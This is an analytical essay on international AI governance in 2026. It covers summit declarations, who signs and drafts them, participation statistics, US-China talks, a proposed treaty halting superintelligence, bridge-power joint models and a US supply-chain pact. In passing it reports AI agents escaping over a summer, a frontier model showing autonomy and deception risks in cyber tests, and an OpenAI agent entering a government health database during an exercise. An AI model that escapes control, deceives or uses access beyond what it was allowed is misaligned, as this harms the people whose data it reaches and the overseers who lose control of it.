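Trump, the American official who addressed the Security Council that week, and others oppose global governance in general, including an international institution with standards and verification. Macron's guests left such an institution out of their text, which may have made it easier for American companies and Britain to sign, but the omission did not persuade the US government to support the text.

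A third complaint is that the signatories cannot make their promises effective. Josh Scott (2026), in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, wrote that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the Paris commitments, or how well they could work without the United States and China. The complaint is weaker for what the developers promised about their own models, because OpenAI can build a shutdown mechanism or publish a test result without the US government signing anything. It applies fully to common standards, which would leave out Google and Meta as well as every developer in China.

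The organisers' main argument is that governments have to start with those willing to act. Støre said the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that lets people keep control of them, and that this required political action. Macron said the risks were real and that countries and companies had to deal with them together. He also said he had obtained commitments from "tous" (everyone) on evaluation, alerts and responsibility. That was an exaggeration, because the US Treasury secretary had taken part without signing.

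Støre compares AI developers with arms companies, but governments license arms makers, control their exports and can close their factories. If AI developers deserve the same treatment, his comparison supports the critics who want licences more than it supports his own initiative, the Call. His best defence is that a stricter text would have attracted fewer than 20 countries, and that many of those countries have little experience of testing a frontier model.

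### First steps at home and between neighbours

In October, Norway's government was preparing a national AI safety strategy while researchers warned about AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats, according to Urke (2026) in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*. The strategy could include the mandatory tests that Støre asked for abroad.

On 12 November, three days after the Paris meeting, Norway also signed an agreement with Britain. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers computing, defence and research as well as safety. Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, are to explore sharing good testing practices and what they know about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The two governments also want their international initiatives to reinforce each other, which could bring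 some of the September demands into Britain's plans for the G20.

The agreement creates no legal duties, and the work depends on each side's available resources. But it names the ministries that will coordinate the work and the bodies that will share their knowledge, which neither group of signatories had done for its larger promises. Norway could learn a good deal from an institute that has tested frontier models for nearly three years, but it would not gain access to the models, which Britain tests only by arrangement with their developers.

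## Who attends, who signs and who drafts

A government can take part in an AI forum by attending the meeting, endorsing the result, helping to write it, or acting on it at home afterwards, and many do only one of these. Few governments have changed their role as much as Norway, which did not endorse the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but three years later was leading a group of 20 countries with a text of its own.

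### The forums side by side

The table counts only states, so it leaves out the EU and other organisations. The summit lists come from the UK government for Bletchley Park, its *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) for the leaders in Seoul, its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* for the ministers there, the Prime Minister of Canada for Paris, and India's Ministry of External Affairs for New Delhi. The regions are the UN's statistical ones, so Asia includes Cyprus, Israel and Türkiye, and Latin America includes the Caribbean.

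| Text or body | States | From Africa, Latin America, Asia (combined share) | United States and China | Legal force | Official check on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, adherents at the end of 2023 | 46 | 1, 7, 5 (28%) | United States only | Not binding | OECD reviews, mostly from governments' own reports |
| G20 AI Principles, 2019 | 19 | 1, 3, 7 (58%) | Both | Not binding | None |
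| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | 7 | 0, 0, 1 (14%) | United States only | Voluntary, for companies | OECD publishes companies' reports without judging them |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 | 3, 2, 11 (57%) | Both | Not binding | None |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 | 0, 0, 3 (30%) | United States only | Not binding | None |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | 3, 2, 10 (56%) | United States only | Not binding | None |
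| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | 9 | 1, 0, 3 (44%) | United States only | Not binding | None |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 | 7, 4, 12 (40%) | China only | Not binding | None |
| UN resolution creating the panel and Dialogue, 2025 | 193 | 54, 33, 47 (69%) | Both, by consensus | Sets up two bodies that can only advise | Assembly review from September 2027 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 | 12, 13, 25 (56%) | Both | Not binding | None |
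| WAICO, August 2026 | 37 | 13, 5, 16 (92%) | China only | Intergovernmental agreement | Not yet settled |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 | 2, 0, 5 (35%) | Neither | Not binding | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 | 1, 0, 2 (33%) | Neither | Not binding | None |

Four times as many African states signed in New Delhi as at Bletchley Park, but their share of the signatures rose only slightly. It was 11 percent at Bletchley and among the ministers in Seoul, 12 percent in Paris and 13 percent in New Delhi. African countries make up 28 percent of the UN's members. Latin America's share stayed at 7 percent until New Delhi, where it doubled.

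The three regions' combined share of signatories was much lower in Paris than at Bletchley, even though France talked more about inclusion than Britain had. The share fell because all 27 EU countries signed individually in Paris, whereas only six had done so at Bletchley and the EU signed for the rest. These percentages depend heavily on how European countries choose to sign, so the number of countries from each region is a safer guide.

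The figures for Asia also need careful interpretation, because the only Asian countries in the Seoul leaders' group were Japan, Singapore and South Korea, all rich countries with strong technology industries.

Only four of the thirteen were accepted by both the United States and China. Three of these have no official check on delivery, and the review of the fourth has not begun.

### Three studies of participation

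The most widely quoted count comes from the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an advisory body that the Secretary-General had set up the year before. Its members took seven initiatives from outside the UN and recorded which states had joined each:

- the OECD and G20 principles of 2019;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention;
- a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI;
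- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers;
- the Bletchley Declaration;
- the Seoul ministers' statement.

A state's membership of the EU or the African Union did not count as participation. Seven states had joined all seven initiatives, and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of Africa's 54 countries, 44 of the 54 in the UN's Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of the 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the group of Western European states and their partners.

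Only G7 members could have joined all seven initiatives, because one belonged to the G7. Counting the initiatives each country joined also gives the same weight to drafting a treaty as to endorsing a finished declaration. China and Kenya had each joined two, which in China's case were the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration.

The membership lists of the seven initiatives match the advisory body's regional totals, so the 118 states that belonged to none of them can be identified and tracked over time. By 2026, 31 of these states had signed the Paris statement, the New Delhi Declaration or both. The other 87 had still signed none of these texts, though a few, such as Algeria, Pakistan and Venezuela, had joined China's organisation in Shanghai. The ITU estimated in 2025 that more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice in AI governance, though it credited India and the African Union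 with helping to shape the Paris summit.

The advisory body thought selective groups were understandable while governments were still experimenting. It argued that these groups would later defeat their own purpose, because common safety rules and responses to cross-border incidents depend on the countries they exclude. It also noted that subjects important to some regions, such as access to computing power and control of training data, rarely reached the main agendas.

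In 2025, Natorski examined how outsiders can join AI frameworks, using public documents, interviews with diplomats and direct observation of UN and military AI meetings. Natorski sorted 17 frameworks by whether they were new and whether their membership was open. Eleven were classified as open, including the G7's Hiroshima Process, which outside countries can support but not amend. A government can therefore join an open framework but may have no part in writing it.

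Okolo and Raji reviewed treaties, declarations, standards and national bills to see where Global Majority countries appeared. They give no overall score, but their examples show where countries stop being involved. They don't regard a government as really included when it is invited to the sidelines of a meeting or signs an agreement that others have already drafted.

### From attendance to implementation

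Participants from more than 100 countries attended the Paris summit, but only 58 states signed the statement. According to Singh and Verdier, 29 states had taken part in a working group on governance in the seven months before the summit, alongside six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. The group did not write the whole statement, so probably fewer than 29 governments helped write it.

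A country can sign a declaration without helping to draft it. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala endorsed the declaration in the days after the summit closed.

A state can also help draft an agreement without signing it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's binding convention, but Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. A treaty places more obligations on a government than a summit declaration does, which may explain the lack of signatures. Costa Rica later signed a voluntary text that was already finished.

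Kenya has been one of the most persistent participants from Africa. Kenya and Rwanda are the only African states to have signed at all four AI summits. Kenya also belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, joined WAICO and signed the Call for Control in September 2026. Its best-documented written contribution is a technical one, the ten fraud tasks its institute contributed to the network's joint test of AI agents. The hosts led the drafting of the summit declarations, and Kenya's contribution to those texts is hard to see.

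At home, Kenya has a permanent institute. Okolo and Raji also describe a 2023 Kenyan bill that would license AI and robotics. Critics called it narrow and said it lacked effective enforcement. The first summit was held that same year, and most of the texts Kenya has signed came too late to have prompted the bill.

Brazil has signed less consistently but drafted more. It endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts but is not listed among the signatories of the Seoul ministers' statement. Chile is the only Latin American country to have signed all four. Brazil adhered to the OECD Principles in 2019 as a non-member, then gained a vote in the Global Partnership on AI. Its best chance to draft came in 2024, when it held the G20 presidency and led work on the leaders' declaration.

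Brazil's AI bill was still before its legislature when Okolo and Raji wrote. The bill sorts systems into excessive and high risk, requires an assessment before a system reaches the market and provides for penalties. No summit declaration contains such categories, but the EU's AI Act does. Brazil may therefore be drawing more on European law than on anything it signed at a summit.

### What keeps governments out

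Lack of interest doesn't explain the gaps very well. In April 2025, two months after seven African states signed in Paris, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI at a summit in Kigali. The journey was shorter and the text was about their own priorities, and either could explain the higher number.

Travel costs and visas are an obstacle to attendance, as Alanoca and Okolo warn about the 2027 summit in Geneva. Okolo and Raji want dedicated funds for travel and policy research. None of them estimates the cost. The UN's Global Dialogue offers indirect evidence of how far these obstacles limit attendance, since it also met in Geneva and still drew delegations from 163 countries. Most governments already keep diplomats in the city who can attend a UN meeting without new funding, but these diplomats are less likely to be AI specialists.

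A small ministry also has to choose among meetings. July 2026 alone included the Global Dialogue in Geneva, the founding of WAICO and the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and a meeting of the network of testing institutes in Seoul. At the UN, a government can join a group of friends on AI led by the United States and Morocco, another led by China and Zambia, or both. Natorski puts the first at about 70 countries and the second at about 80, and attributes uneven involvement at the UN partly to differences in diplomatic capacity. Involvement is uneven in regional forums too. Argentina and Costa Rica attended the first Latin American ministerial summit on AI ethics in 2023 but were absent from the 17-country working group that followed. Natorski does not say why.

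Sending an official is of limited use if nobody at home can assess a technical proposal. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad, and note that foreign companies can pay more than local institutions. Kenya's institute listed a third as many contributors to the joint tests as Singapore's did.

Training more specialists would take money that few donors have offered. The UN's advisory body estimated that building AI capacity in poorer countries would cost between $350 million and $1 billion a year, and found no global fund with the size and mandate to provide that money. A UN development fund had opened a stream for digital projects in 2023, but by the time of the body's report it had paid for one project, worth $250,000.

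Hosts create some of the barriers. Until New Delhi, the AI summits were by invitation only, and an invitation could cover only part of the event. In Seoul, 27 states signed the ministers' statement, but only ten of them backed the leaders' text. The other 17 included India and every signatory from Africa and Latin America, Kenya among them.

Even an invited government may see the text too late to change much. The Council of the European Union opened its procedure for approving the Paris statement on 5 February 2025 and closed it the following evening, four days before the summit began. Italy noted that it would decide later whether to join the new public-interest AI platform because it did not yet have enough details. Italy is a G7 member with a large diplomatic service, so a small country without a place in the preparations would probably have known less.

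Better funding would not solve this last problem, because even a delegate from Malawi with paid travel and a doctorate in machine learning could not amend a finished text. Hosts could circulate drafts earlier at almost no cost, but they would then have to consider the amendments that other states propose.

### Whether more signatures made the texts weaker

A small group should find it easier to agree on something precise, and the four summits seem to support this. The most precise of their ministerial or general texts about frontier AI came from Seoul, where 27 states described the capabilities that worried them and planned to propose risk thresholds by the next summit. The Bletchley text, with 28 states, named the main dangers but included no such plan. The texts from Paris, with 58 states, and New Delhi, with 90, were vaguer still. If size and precision were unrelated, the order of precision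 would match the order of size this closely only one time in 24.

The odds are less impressive than they sound. After Seoul, each summit was larger than the last, and a new host chose a new theme. The US government also changed between Seoul and Paris. Any of these changes, or simply the passage of time, could have made the texts vaguer. Precision is also relative. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* complained that even the ministers' statement lacked specificity.

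The other forums don't fit the pattern. The 19 states in the G20 adopted very general principles in 2019, and so did a smaller G20 gathering in North Carolina in 2026. The 2025 UN resolution, which 193 states accepted, is precise about the bodies it created, down to the number of experts and the length of their terms, and the UN then carried most of this out. Governments could be precise about a committee of their own, but a precise promise about frontier models would have bound companies in two countries, or those countries' governments.

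Extra countries can dilute a text only if they help write it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala can't have weakened the New Delhi Declaration, because the text was complete before they signed. Most of the 13 countries that joined the series in Paris probably had little to do with the draft either.

It is more plausible that hosts weaken texts in advance to attract signatures. India wanted broad support, and its declaration left out nearly everything American officials had reportedly disliked in Paris. But India would then have been accommodating one powerful government, which is little evidence of what happens when hosts invite Bhutan or Botswana.

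Successive drafts, with a record of who asked for each change, would settle the matter, but little of this is public. For example, the Paris sentence on mapping AI governance became weaker between the draft and the final version, and nobody has said who wanted the change. The cases show that a small group can still produce a vague text and that a large group can produce a precise one. But there are too few cases, and they differ in too many other ways, to show how much difference each additional country makes.

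## Whether taking part gives non-leading states influence

A state that builds no frontier models has roughly six ways to affect them. It can host meetings and choose their subjects, offer technical expertise, set conditions for selling in its market, control something developers need, build models jointly with other states, or join a leading state's bloc. Here, a state has influence if it gets a developer or a leading state to do something they would not otherwise have done. By that standard, a phrase in a declaration is little evidence of influence until somebody acts on it.

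### Hosts and testers

Hosting is the easiest of the six to observe. When France called the Security Council's briefing on frontier AI in September 2026, officials from both leading states had to state their positions in public. AI was already getting wide attention that week. The NYU Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Summit hosts contributed somewhat to that increase, but ChatGPT and the AI agents that escaped over the summer probably contributed more.

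Comparing the Paris and New Delhi summits gives some evidence of what a host can achieve. France kept wording on the environment and the UN that American officials disliked, and the United States did not sign. The United States did sign in New Delhi, where India had left out most of that wording. In both cases the host controlled the agenda but did not change the US position. The best counterexample is Seoul, where the hosts got companies to accept a deadline for publishing safety frameworks, and several published theirs just before it.

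Expertise gives a state more influence, because a government that can test a model may learn something its developer missed. Britain does not lead in AI, but its AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, one of the most capable American models, behaved alarmingly during cyber tests. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report in *Access is Not Safety* that the institute said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But for unreleased models the institute still depends on what developers choose to share.

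### Whether a rule in Brussels changes a model in California

A large market gives a government something to bargain with. Companies that wanted European customers had to follow the EU's data-protection law, and many applied its standards everywhere, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. AI rules may not spread the same way.

Schwab and colleagues set out both sides of this argument. Christoph (2026) thinks AI compliance is easier to divide by market than data-protection compliance. To obey the data-protection law, firms rebuilt the systems that stored and processed people's data, and then had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere but give only its European customers the full risk assessments. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each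 market would be expensive, so the Code becomes the global baseline for companies that sign it.

Which side is right depends on the type of rule. A company can't protect a model's weights from theft in Europe alone, so Iradukunda is probably right about that kind of duty, but a duty to publish a summary is easy to confine to one market. Even the stricter duties give limited influence, since a developer could release a model in Europe late or not at all.

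Few other governments have tried. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published the most detailed study so far of what these states have put into their rules. They examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and read laws, official guidance, codes of practice, national strategies and bills. They recorded individual provisions in four areas:

- assessing systemic risks;
- evaluating models and verifying the results;
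- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

Where they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provision, they recorded the absence as a finding. People who knew particular jurisdictions helped check the findings, which describe the rules as of 30 July 2026.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had at least one in every area. Only five had more than one in every area. Binding rules were much rarer, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, binding duties mostly fall on businesses that deploy or buy AI, online platforms, and firms that regulators already supervised for other reasons.

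Governments also preferred to prohibit conduct, and wrote rules about what a person or company does with a system nearly four times as often as rules about what a system can do. A ban on using AI to make a weapon lets the authorities act against a person who tries, but it doesn't stop a company from releasing a model that could help.

Schwab and colleagues wanted to test a critique by Anton Leicht, who thinks that people working on AI governance have misjudged what these states can achieve. Leicht's argument has several parts:

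- The EU's AI Act has faltered. Governments have repeatedly delayed it, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically risky.
- International agreements can't bind a US government that treats control of its own AI industry as a strategic necessity.
- Rules with effects abroad used to work when foreign leaders paid little attention to technology regulation, and they now pay a great deal.
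- States without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruption and get few of its gains, so trying to constrain the frontier from outside is a poor use of their effort.

The results support much of Leicht's argument. After several years of activity, nearly all these governments had left developers unregulated. But Schwab and colleagues studied texts, which can't show whether stricter rules would fail or backfire, as Leicht expects. They conclude, more hopefully, that a government can fill gaps in its own law before there is an international agreement, and that these states are well placed to build the practical systems such an agreement would need. A modest example is a common form for reporting incidents, which would not require US approval.

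### What the Dutch can withhold

Some non-leading states control things that frontier developers can't easily replace. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, compares AI chips with nuclear technology in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). According to Belfield, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, but many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. So in principle, the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, has a stronger position than most nuclear exporters.

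The Dutch government has used its control over ASML's exports to keep the company's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it began to require licences for some older ones. These controls affect who can train frontier models, so they are among the most consequential things any non-leading state has done about AI. But the Dutch acted at American urging, and they did not ask either leading state for anything on AI safety in return.

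A country can influence a leading state by withholding something it needs, as China did with rare earths. China restricted exports of these metals in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and a year later the White House was still negotiating to get shipments back to normal, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This would be much riskier for the Netherlands, which relies on the United States for its defence. ASML would also lose sales, and its machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate through the same supply chain.

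Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The agency could grow out of the network of testing institutes and the summits. The agreement would give countries that want chips a reason to accept safety rules, but the few governments that control the supply would first have to agree on those rules. The United States, which designs most of the chips, now opposes global governance of AI.

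### The case that only Washington and Beijing matter

These difficulties support the simpler view that nothing important will happen until the United States and China agree, and that other countries' declarations distract from the negotiation between them. Each government fears that if it slows its own companies, the other will take the lead, and no third country can remove that fear or force either of them to act. When the United States cut off foreign access to two models in June 2026, even its closest allies could only complain.

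The sceptics can also point out that the two leading states made an arrangement on AI in 2026 without involving any of the forums.

The plan for US-China talks on AI began in May, when President Trump visited Beijing. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026)). On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to talks between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

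President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The leaders agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and on a channel through which each government could tell the other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements side by side. They match closely, but the White House statement uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", a term Trump prefers, where the Chinese one uses "AI", and it gives the expected date of the next exchange as "by" November rather than "in" November. The choice of term matters a little, because superintelligence usually means something far beyond today's models, and a channel for incidents has to cover existing systems.

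The same summit produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to keep the relationship stable.

Bessent later described the channel as a direct way for either side to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. He also expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments had not said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. As of 17 November, they had not announced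 a date for the next exchange.

A warning without agreed rules could do harm. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the two countries have no shared understanding of when an incident deserves notice or how to respond, so one side might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought they might start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, though distrust could hinder even that.

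### A treaty with two governments in charge

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much stronger agreement between the same two states, with a halt that might last for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction.

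The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that runs the agreement. The main rules limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, training is forbidden. This is a hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law, and several models from 2025 would already have been over it.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring.
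- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, there are no limits on training.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies, inspectors and whistleblowers would help find hidden chips. The agreement would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, since it would let developers do more with less computing power. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project if it had to.

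Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets and governments could abuse some of the powers. They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Most non-leading states would face a further drawback. A university in Nairobi, for example, could have to move a modest cluster of chips into a monitored facility under rules that its government had no vote on.

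### Replies to the sceptics

The draft treaty is a good argument against the claim that only the United States and China matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join, and expect that the Council may admit states with "specific leverage" over AI development. New chips are also easiest to count at the factories that make them, which are mostly outside both countries.

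A bilateral channel also has trouble dealing with harm to third countries. On 23 September, two days before Xi's visit ended, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics in June, during an internal exercise at the company. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Nothing in the channel's published terms would get such news to Australia sooner, because the channel runs only between the United States and China.

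A larger bargain could also take a very long time. In the first round of American–Chinese talks, the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted an end to export controls on chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States should still refuse to trade chips for safety promises, and calls a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable". It notes that China has since invested more in AI safety, which may give the two sides more to talk about.

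The sceptics are right that no coalition of other states can halt frontier development while both leading states want it to continue. But many measures well short of a halt would be useful, and the published arrangement of September 2026 contains few of them. The OECD already has a definition of an AI incident, and several institutes have experience comparing tests. The United States and China could use both to decide what deserves a warning, although China did not help write the definition and might want its own.

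### Carney and the bridge powers

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has made the best-known political case for middle powers to act together. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he warned that countries not at the table end up on the menu. He wanted democracies to cooperate on AI so they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. McElroy saw similar thinking behind Carney's visit to Europe that September (*As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, 2026). In November, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in China, Carney called the lack of global governance on AI an "enormous risk" and cited dangers to the economy, biological security, democracy and human dignity (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an 'enormous risk'*, 2026).

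The speeches are clearer about why countries might combine than about what they would do together. Canada signed both autumn joint calls on frontier AI, but most of its partners in the September call did not sign the November one. Canada also sells most of its exports to the United States, so a major confrontation with that country would do it serious harm. Middle powers share a fear of dependence, but Singapore, Germany and Brazil do not depend on the same country for the same things.

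Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, and Andersson Lipcsey, who works at Accelerate Europe, propose a more concrete plan, in which several mid-sized economies, which they call bridge powers, would build frontier models together. Their argument starts from June 2026, when the EU's cybersecurity agency gained access to a powerful American model and lost it ten days later. They argue that a country like Sweden now has two bad choices. It can rely on foreign models that another government may switch off, or it can use less AI and fall behind.

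A few countries would begin by sharing costs, access and the main decisions, and others could join later. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while partners contributed more computing power or specialised data. The members could not lose access to their own models and would decide how to train them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey think control over training matters most for safety, because developers make many of the important choices during training and testing.

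The plan depends on distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model. Until recently, developers had to put huge numbers of chips in one place. Techniques for distributed training have improved quickly since 2023, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the most useful ones at the scale of the largest models.

There are four serious objections:

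- Computing power. Europe has about a tenth as much operational AI computing power as the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a large gap until at least 2030. Pooling chips doesn't create more of them, and the partnership would still have to buy American designs.
- Money. In 2024, Belfield projected that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people, after cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. The bridge powers would have to find sums like these and keep paying after elections.
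- Safety. Another frontier developer could intensify the race. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not be careful by default, though they think it could avoid some of the commercial pressure on private companies.
- Verification. Many plans for limiting AI assume that a huge training run is easy to spot. Belfield says that his own proposals would be much less compelling if distributed training advanced, and that is exactly what the bridge powers need.

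The last objection means that a government can't easily support both of the large current proposals, because the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would make the bridge powers' frontier model illegal.

Belfield's paper describes a version that avoids part of the cost problem, in which the United States leads a public–private project open to its allies. He thinks it could be more secure and more legitimate than a race between companies or single states. Allies would join mainly for access to chips, but they would then depend on American decisions.

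### The American supply-chain pact

Other governments have chosen to work within a leading state's bloc. In mid-November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, the State Department's programme to protect the supply of chips, minerals, energy and infrastructure for AI.

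The signatories agreed to treat protecting these supply chains as a "shared endeavour" (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). They promised to better protect sensitive AI technology that could give an adversary a military or intelligence advantage, according to iNews24's *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026), a Korean summary of a *Financial Times* report. They will also identify infrastructure vulnerable to Chinese interference and set up working groups on weak points in supply. One task is to create economic hubs that attract AI investment, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026).

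Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission would sign the following week. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted nine partners. The Dutch signature would matter most because ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, is based in the Netherlands.

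A partner gets investment, information about shortages and a place in the working groups. It may also hope for better access to American models. In return, it helps to keep technology from China, which could retaliate. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the group an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the supply chain. The reported terms cover theft and supply but not whether the models are safe.

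Five of the pact's nine partners were asking for stricter safety measures while helping the United States to secure its lead. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had signed the Nordic leaders' call in September, and Britain and Japan had signed the French one a few days earlier. The five may see no contradiction, since a state can want American technology and also want it tested.

A state courted by both blocs could gain influence. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claim Washington wanted the September talks on AI because it feared losing ground, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 mostly Global South countries in July. If so, those countries helped bring about the incident channel simply by signing the partnerships. But Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold government talks about AI, which makes this less likely.

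### If these states had stayed away

The fairest test of influence is to ask what would have happened without these states. In the table, evidence is strong if dates or documents link their action to the result and no other explanation works as well, and weak if the result would probably have happened anyway.

| Claimed effect | Likely outcome without them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and South Korea got more companies to publish safety frameworks | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still have had theirs, but several others might not | Strong for publication, weak for safer models |
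| The EU put legal duties on frontier developers | American state laws might still have come, without Europe's duty to evaluate models | Strong for the duties, moderate for changes in practice |
| Britain's institute found dangers in unreleased or restricted models | American testers would have found some of them | Moderate |
| Britain and its partners gave governments a shared scientific report | Scientists would have published the same research separately | Strong for the report, weak for any policy that followed |
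| Singapore, Japan, Kenya and others exposed weak safeguards outside English | Developers might have found the problems later | Strong for the findings, no clear evidence of changed models |
| The Netherlands limited China's supply of advanced chips | The United States would have had to rely on its hold over American parts | Strong for the effect, weak for independent Dutch influence |
| The G7 restored foreign access to Anthropic's models in 2026 | Washington would probably have lifted the order anyway | Weak |
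| Other states brought about the American–Chinese incident channel | The two leaders would probably have agreed on it anyway | Weak |

The grades are highest where a government made something itself or had legal power over a company, and lowest where it had to persuade a leading state. They reflect influence on documents more than reductions in danger, because nobody has measured how much safer any of these steps made a frontier model.

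Other countries could have replaced some of the hosts. If Britain had not held a summit in 2023, France or Canada might have held one within a year or two, though perhaps without China and with less discussion of catastrophic risk. Staying away from the summits might even have had a benefit if weak promises made there gave governments an excuse to postpone laws, but the records of Britain and South Korea don't clearly show that this happened.

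A single small state probably makes even less difference. Kenya's signature almost certainly did not change the wording of the summit declarations, but its fraud tasks and Kiswahili speakers improved the joint tests run by the institutes' network.
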